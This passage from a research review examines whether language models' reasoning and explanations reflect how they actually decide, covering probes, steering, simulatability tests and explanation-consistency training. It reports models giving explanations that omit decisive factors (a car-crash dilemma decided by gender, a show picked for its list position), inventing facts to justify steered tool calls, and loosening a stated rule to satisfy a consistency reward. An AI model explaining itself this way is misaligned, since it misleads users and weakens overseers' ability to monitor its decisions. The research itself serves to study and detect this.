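The paper's summary gives different savings, up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, without stating the thresholds. The savings in the table don't mean that half of R1's reasoning on the harder questions was unnecessary, because the threshold for those questions was lower and the Python case shows that even 90% confidence can be premature.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answers to find the sentence where each of three open models settled on an answer. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the *commitment boundary*. In a typical response from gpt-oss-20b to a maths problem, that rise was 4.6 times as large as the next largest. Gemma 4 26B often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

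Scalena and colleagues found that model family mattered more than task difficulty, which seems to contradict *Reasoning Theater*. Some of the difference probably arises because they excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without any reasoning. We would expect the most performative reasoning on those questions.

To test whether the text after the boundary still mattered, they altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered the same share after it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The two tests aren't quite equivalent, because altering the later text left the earlier reasoning intact, while the test of the earlier text removed everything after the boundary. The answer also changed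 in 28% of runs when half the later numbers were altered, so the model still made some use of that text.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found early settling in a different kind of task. They had gpt-oss-20b move around a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At many points in its reasoning, they forced it to choose one of four moves. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. In 753 decisions, they could also identify where the text committed to a move. This was usually well after the preferred move had stopped changing, by a median of 523 tokens.

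This definition of settling relies on hindsight, because nobody can tell which change of preference is the last until the reasoning ends. A settled preference was also easy to overturn, even though it would have lasted through the rest of the model's own reasoning. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. This switched the model's choice 62.5% of the time even when it had given its eventual move a probability of at least 95%.

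Forcing an answer also changes the situation being measured. Scalena and colleagues note that the request may push a model to commit when it would otherwise have kept deliberating. They also caution that the later text may do things other than change the answer, such as adjust the model's confidence or help with follow-up questions.

### The final answer or the next word

When a model is about to write "B", its activations must contain the information needed to write it, whether B is its final answer or an option it will then reject. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) points out that a researcher could mistake this information for a decision.

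They tested this with logic puzzles that had several candidate answers. They used responses that ended with the right answer but named a wrong candidate first, and in each one they found the token just before that wrong candidate. They then trained two probes of the same design on the activations for that token, one to predict the candidate the model was about to name and the other to predict the model's final answer. The table shows the probes' accuracy, with chance accuracy in brackets.

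| Model | Candidate about to appear | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

Han and colleagues subtract the guessing rate from each accuracy and call the difference between the results the *emission gap*. Qwen's gap is (96.6 − 23.4) − (22.1 − 18.6), or about 70 percentage points. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it. A probe's accuracy rose from 18.2% sixteen tokens before Qwen's conclusion named the answer to 85.7% one token before.

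To check whether the probes could detect final answers, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. At a tenth of its full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy on Qwen to 31.7%, so the probe could detect at least that kind of signal. The models may also not have worked out the answer yet, since Llama did no better than chance on these puzzles when it had to answer without reasoning.

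The result reversed with Qwen3 8B, MMLU questions and an attention probe, a set-up closer to that of *Reasoning Theater*. At one layer, the probe's accuracy was 63 percentage points above the baseline for the final answer and 23 points above it for the next option. Even before the text had mentioned any option, accuracy for the final answer was 40 points above the baseline. On the 102 questions that Qwen got wrong, the probe predicted Qwen's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, which shows that it tracked the model's answer rather than the correct one.

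Han and colleagues can't say what caused the reversal, because the model, the task, the probe and the positions all changed together. They tried to run a matched comparison, but some of the probes failed to train.

Their work therefore supports the finding that a model's final answer can be read early. The "New World Order" case also fits this finding, because a probe that tracked the next option would have changed its prediction as R1 went through all four. The critique applies to the further claim that the model has already decided. A probe may predict a model's answer before the model has decided, much as someone who knows a colleague's habits can predict her lunch order before she has thought about lunch.

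A claim about what a model "believes" its answer to be should state how the researcher inferred this. "A probe gave B a probability of 90%" and "the model chose B when interrupted" are both acceptable grounds, but neither shows that the early answer produced the final one. To test that, a researcher has to alter the early answer and see whether the output changes.

### Altering the early answer

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried this with five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, not specially trained in long reasoning. The models answered yes/no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. A single-token probe worked because it only had to read one fixed position, the last token before the reasoning. On three of the four tasks, the probe usually predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9. It did worse on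 the fourth, logical deduction, where reasoning also made most of the models more accurate.

They then used the direction the probe had found to steer each model towards the opposite answer. This often reversed the answer, and more often than an equally large push in a random direction did. In one case, a model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. After steering, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and called the sentence plausible.

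Cox and colleagues used another model to classify the reasoning behind the reversed answers. In a sample of 200, 47 had false premises that supported the new answer, 40 had true premises that didn't support it, and 108 had false premises that didn't support it. Many of the reversals therefore came with incoherent text, which may be partly a side effect of strong steering.

The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards the word "yes" or "no", without changing an earlier decision. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, steering had a negligible effect compared with random pushes. They suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they write.

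Other reasoning models did respond to steering. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B would call an external tool, such as a weather service. Before the first word of reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9. At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether it pushed toward or away from calling the tool. Steering with a vector taken from an unrelated task reversed none.

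In one example, a user asked to hear "Baby Shark", but the only available tool changed the volume. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote reasoning that led it to set the volume to 100. Two judges agreed on a description of 58 of the responses in which steering made Qwen call a tool on this benchmark. In 53 of those, the reasoning included invented facts or intentions to justify the call.

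Cox and colleagues think their probes found general concepts such as "implausible", which imply an answer to a particular question, so the steering may have changed one of these concepts rather than the answer itself. Similarly, the direction for calling a tool might represent the belief that a suitable tool is available. If these interpretations are right, the model's early answer follows from a belief about its input, and an explanation should report that belief.

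Attempts to change decisions partway through the reasoning have had mixed results. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes experiments on school maths problems that copied the activations for a single token of a chain of thought into another run. This often let the second run reach the solution, so the activations contained usable information, though the original run may not have used it. In the grid task, Okcu and colleagues found that steering produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as random steering. Replacing all the activations at one layer for the last 12 tokens produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

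The evidence that an early answer causes the final one is strongest for small models and simple two-way choices. *Reasoning Theater* includes no intervention on the activations of R1 or GPT-OSS 120B. For those models, we know that the answer is often available early and that much of the later text doesn't change it, but we don't know whether the early signal causes the final answer.

### Staying silent about confidence and hiding a reason

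Suppose the loan model settles on a refusal as soon as it reads the application, because of the debt. It then writes ten paragraphs of apparent deliberation and concludes that the debt is too high. The text misrepresents when the model settled, but it gives the right reason. Lanham and colleagues note more generally that reasoning written after the answer is fixed can still be faithful.

Suppose another model remains uncertain until its last paragraph. The postcode leads it to dwell on the debt, and its confidence in refusing rises with each point it makes. The probe and the monitor would improve together, so the performativity rate would be close to zero, even though the explanation would never mention the postcode.

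Performative reasoning need not be an attempt to hide anything. Boppana and colleagues point out that developers train reasoning models mainly to reach correct answers. Staying relevant and avoiding falsehoods usually help with that, but stopping promptly or stating confidence early doesn't. They acknowledge that this explanation works less well when a model argues for an answer it reached because of a hint it doesn't mention.

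A model can still cause problems by not revealing how confident it is. If it writes "I'm not sure yet" when it would give the same answer at every later point, it misleads readers about how much the remaining text matters. A monitor that relies on the text will also detect a harmful decision later than it could have.

An early answer also helps a researcher look for a hidden reason. If the loan model has settled on an answer before it writes anything, whatever decided that answer must already be in the application or in the model's own assumptions. The researcher can therefore change the debt or the postcode and make the model answer immediately, before any written reasoning can affect the result.

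## Testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour

Changing the debt or the postcode tests one possible reason at a time. We can also judge an explanation as a whole by its *simulatability*, which is how much it helps an observer predict the model's answers to new inputs. If the explanation for a refused loan is that the debt was too high, a reader should find it easier to predict the model's decision on a similar applicant who owes less.

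### Measuring the gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use other language models as the observers. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. An observer sees the question, the answer and a related question, and predicts how the model will answer the related one.
3. The observer makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
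4. The model answers the related question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

An observer that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, so they divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, the normalised gain is 0.08/0.30, or about 27%. The explanation removed that share of the observer's errors. A negative gain means the explanation made the predictions worse.

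SCSuff has the model write the related inputs, but Mayne and colleagues take them from existing datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In most of these datasets, paired records differ in at most two features. Using real records avoids the medically inconsistent patients that a language model can create when it edits one feature at a time.

Another goal was a test that would still work on the newest models. Hint tests produce less evidence as models stop following hints, and Anthropic dropped its hint test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

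### How much explanations helped

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models with five observers on 7,000 pairs of questions. On average, every model's explanations helped the observers predict its behaviour, with normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
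| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The gain rose with size among the Qwen models, but not among the proprietary ones. It also varied by subject, from an average of 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse, with a gain of −30.4%.

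Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect by asking two models the same questions repeatedly. An observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35% for both, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

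The last column of the table counts explanations that the paper calls "highly misleading" (an earlier version called them "egregiously" unfaithful). In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved. Its explanation never mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

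Across models, between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading by this definition, which requires only that all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation. Some of them may have been wrong before reading it too, so the figure is an upper limit on how often an explanation turned all five observers from right to wrong.

### Does a model know more about itself than others do?

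Any sensible explanation might help a reader predict the model's behaviour better, even one unrelated to the model's own reasons. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If the model's own explanation helps more than the replacement, it must contain something specific to that model.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would quit. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's cited the low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers to the related question, which described someone with more education who had been at the company longer. All five observers predicted a model's answer correctly when they had its own explanation, and incorrectly when they had the other model's.

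On average, a model's own explanations had a small but consistent advantage over those of other models. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. For Gemma 3, which had the smallest difference, the gains were 35.0% and 33.2%. Other models' explanations provided roughly 90% of the benefit, so most of what helped the observers was not specific to the model.

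The paper overstates its findings when it concludes that explanations contain information that no one could derive from the model's inputs and outputs. The other models had not studied that model's past decisions, and had only explained why they gave the same answer themselves. In a post about the paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that a model might inspect its own reasoning, or might have learned facts about itself during training.

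Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran a stricter test. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change Qwen's behaviour, using the same 23,944 examples for both. They then did the same for Llama's behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. With enough examples, another model may therefore be able to predict a model's behaviour as well as the model itself can, whatever self-knowledge it has. However, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models on a narrower task.

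### What the observer already knows

The gain depends on the observer as well as the explanation. Without an explanation, Mayne and colleagues' observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. With an explanation, this fell to between 12% and 20%. Some of the gain may therefore come from text that makes the observer expect consistency, whatever reasons it gives.

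The test can also understate the value of an accurate explanation when the observer is knowledgeable, because that observer would have predicted the decision anyway. The paper's figures give a normalised gain of about 23% for the two strongest observers and 33% to 36% for the other three, although the two strongest saw fewer of the cases.

The opposite can happen when an explanation contains information about the task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted the models' answers to other questions about the same passages. They compared the models' own explanations with *verbalised feature attributions*, sentences reporting which parts of the passage most influenced the answer. Hong and Roth identified these parts by altering the passage and measuring how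 the output changed.

| Explanation given to the observer | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 10 to 17 |
| Post-hoc rationale | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential evidence, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | About 2 |
| The most influential word, in a fixed template | −1 to 1 |

A plain report of the most influential sentence helped much more than the model's own post-hoc rationale. Rewording this evidence into smoother prose removed most of the benefit, so the benefit did not come from fluency.

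The large gain from chains of thought overstates how much they reveal about a particular model, because they also help the observer solve the new question. In one example, the observer had to predict a model's answer to a question about when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. It first guessed 1890. After reading in the chain of thought that the passage didn't mention such an office, it correctly changed its prediction to "no answer". Llama's chains of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, but they also improved predictions of the other models' answers by 18 points on average.

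Chains of thought don't always help people predict a model's behaviour more than explanations written for the user do. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations helped more for the Qwen 3 models, possibly because the chains of thought were over five times as long and the relevant parts were harder to find.

### A helpful explanation can still omit a decisive belief

Suppose an observer predicts the loan model's decisions on 100 applications similar to the one it refused. The debt differs in 80 of them, and only the postcode differs in the other 20. The explanation mentions only the debt.

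| What differs | Applications | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The debt | 80 | 56 | 68 |
| The postcode | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 78 |

The normalised gain is the same 27% as before. But the observer does worse on the applications with a different postcode, because the explanation suggests that postcodes don't matter. The overall gain would be higher if fewer applications had a different postcode. An auditor should therefore calculate the gain separately for each feature that changes.

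Mayne and colleagues did a similar breakdown for highly misleading explanations. In predictions of whether breast cancer would return, these were 1.83 times as common when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy. In predictions of income, differences in race, sex or age had almost no effect on how common such explanations were. This suggests that the models weren't systematically hiding the influence of those traits in that task, but an average can't rule out individual cases like GPT-5.2's choice between the men and the women.

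### Explaining unexpected behaviour in real conversations

Questions based on tables of data are much tidier than most conversations with a language model. Karvonen and colleagues developed CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find and explain odd behaviour on real prompts. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
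2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, measuring how often the behaviour occurs after each one.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 answers, it misstated the range of numbers the function could return. When the agent renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. Gemma had relied on the parameter names instead of working through the arithmetic.

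CHIVE produced 1,408 investigations of Gemma from 4,714 prompts, and each investigation cost roughly $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. After filtering out vague or unreliable cases, they had 1,294 claims, about half of them true. The true and false labels come from measured changes in behaviour, so they don't depend on the agent's explanation being right.

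Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims from the conversation alone, with an AUC of 0.814. Karvonen and colleagues also gave it three tools that interpret Gemma's activations, including a natural language autoencoder. None of them improved the AUC, which was between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. The autoencoder's descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but included a statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit had mattered.

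The models' own explanations didn't help either. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B why they had behaved as they did, and gave the replies to five observers of varying ability. On average, the observers did no better with the replies than with the conversation alone. This differs from Mayne and colleagues' result, probably because the tasks were so different. A model asked about heart disease can cite familiar risk factors, and it probably relies on some of them. CHIVE looks for behaviour that seems unexpected, where a standard explanation is least likely to be right.

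It also finds omissions that nobody planted. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3 8B always included *Phineas and Ferb*. The reason given in its chain of thought was that the show was a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. A reader who believed the explanation would have expected Qwen to keep choosing the show after the move.

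### Training explanations to match behaviour

*Self-CTRL* trains a model so that its general descriptions of its behaviour agree with its responses to particular requests. A jury of language models scores the agreement. The training can change the descriptions, the responses or both.

With Llama 3.1 8B, training the descriptions raised the normalised gain from −9% to 81% on 400 borderline requests. When another model used the descriptions to write requests that Llama should refuse, the training raised the share Llama refused from 36% to 92%. Training the responses instead reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but the gain was −29%. Training both gave a gain of 66% and a success rate of 3.5%.

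Agreement also improved on two categories of request that the researchers had left out of training. They didn't test requests designed to trick the model, and they expect the method to miss rare behaviour.

A model can also satisfy this kind of reward without giving a useful explanation. In early attempts, models often described their policy as "be safe" in every situation. The researchers responded by asking for specific conditions and adding other rewards. Even then, some descriptions became consistent with the model's behaviour because they ruled out less. Llama's original description ruled out promoting discrimination, yet the model agreed to review university applications for signs that minority candidates might not fit in. After training, its rule about hate speech prohibited only things like suicide instructions and recipes for explosives. It still agreed to review the applications,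 and every juror now judged the rule and the response consistent. The new rule predicts the response better, but it no longer mentions discrimination.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for a different kind of training, the *Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank*. It contains over 85,000 answers from two small Llama models and 428,000 explanations of those answers, with estimates of how much each word in the question influenced each answer and explanation. Its score, like CC-SHAP, compares the words' influence on the answer with their influence on the explanation, but it does so by ranking the words by influence.

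For each question, the model was trained to prefer the best of five explanations to the worst. On common-sense questions, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average rank correlation from 0.18 to 0.21. Training on the best explanations alone lowered it to 0.11, so the model seems to have needed the contrast with the worst ones.

The improvement carried over to other sets of questions, but mostly not to other ways of estimating influence. Admoni and colleagues compared LIME with a method based on how sensitive the output is to small changes in the model's representation of each word. The two methods ranked the same explanation best about 20% of the time, which is what we would expect by chance with five explanations to choose from. A model trained to satisfy one of these measures may therefore not improve on the other.

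*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) recommends guarding against this by training a model on one kind of explanation and testing it on others. Karvonen and colleagues did something similar, using the data from CHIVE to train models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on new investigations, including some from a different source of prompts. They also became much better at judging whether a planted hint had changed their answer, although their training hadn't targeted hints.

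Training the same models to write full explanations worked less well. The new explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. In one test, users asked who was at fault in a personal dispute and gave their own opinion first. Before training, Qwen3 8B attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 1% of cases, whether or not the opinion had changed it. After training, it did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 82% of the cases where it hadn't. A test that only counted how often the model acknowledged opinions that had changed its verdict would have recorded the rise from 1% to 84% but missed the false attributions.
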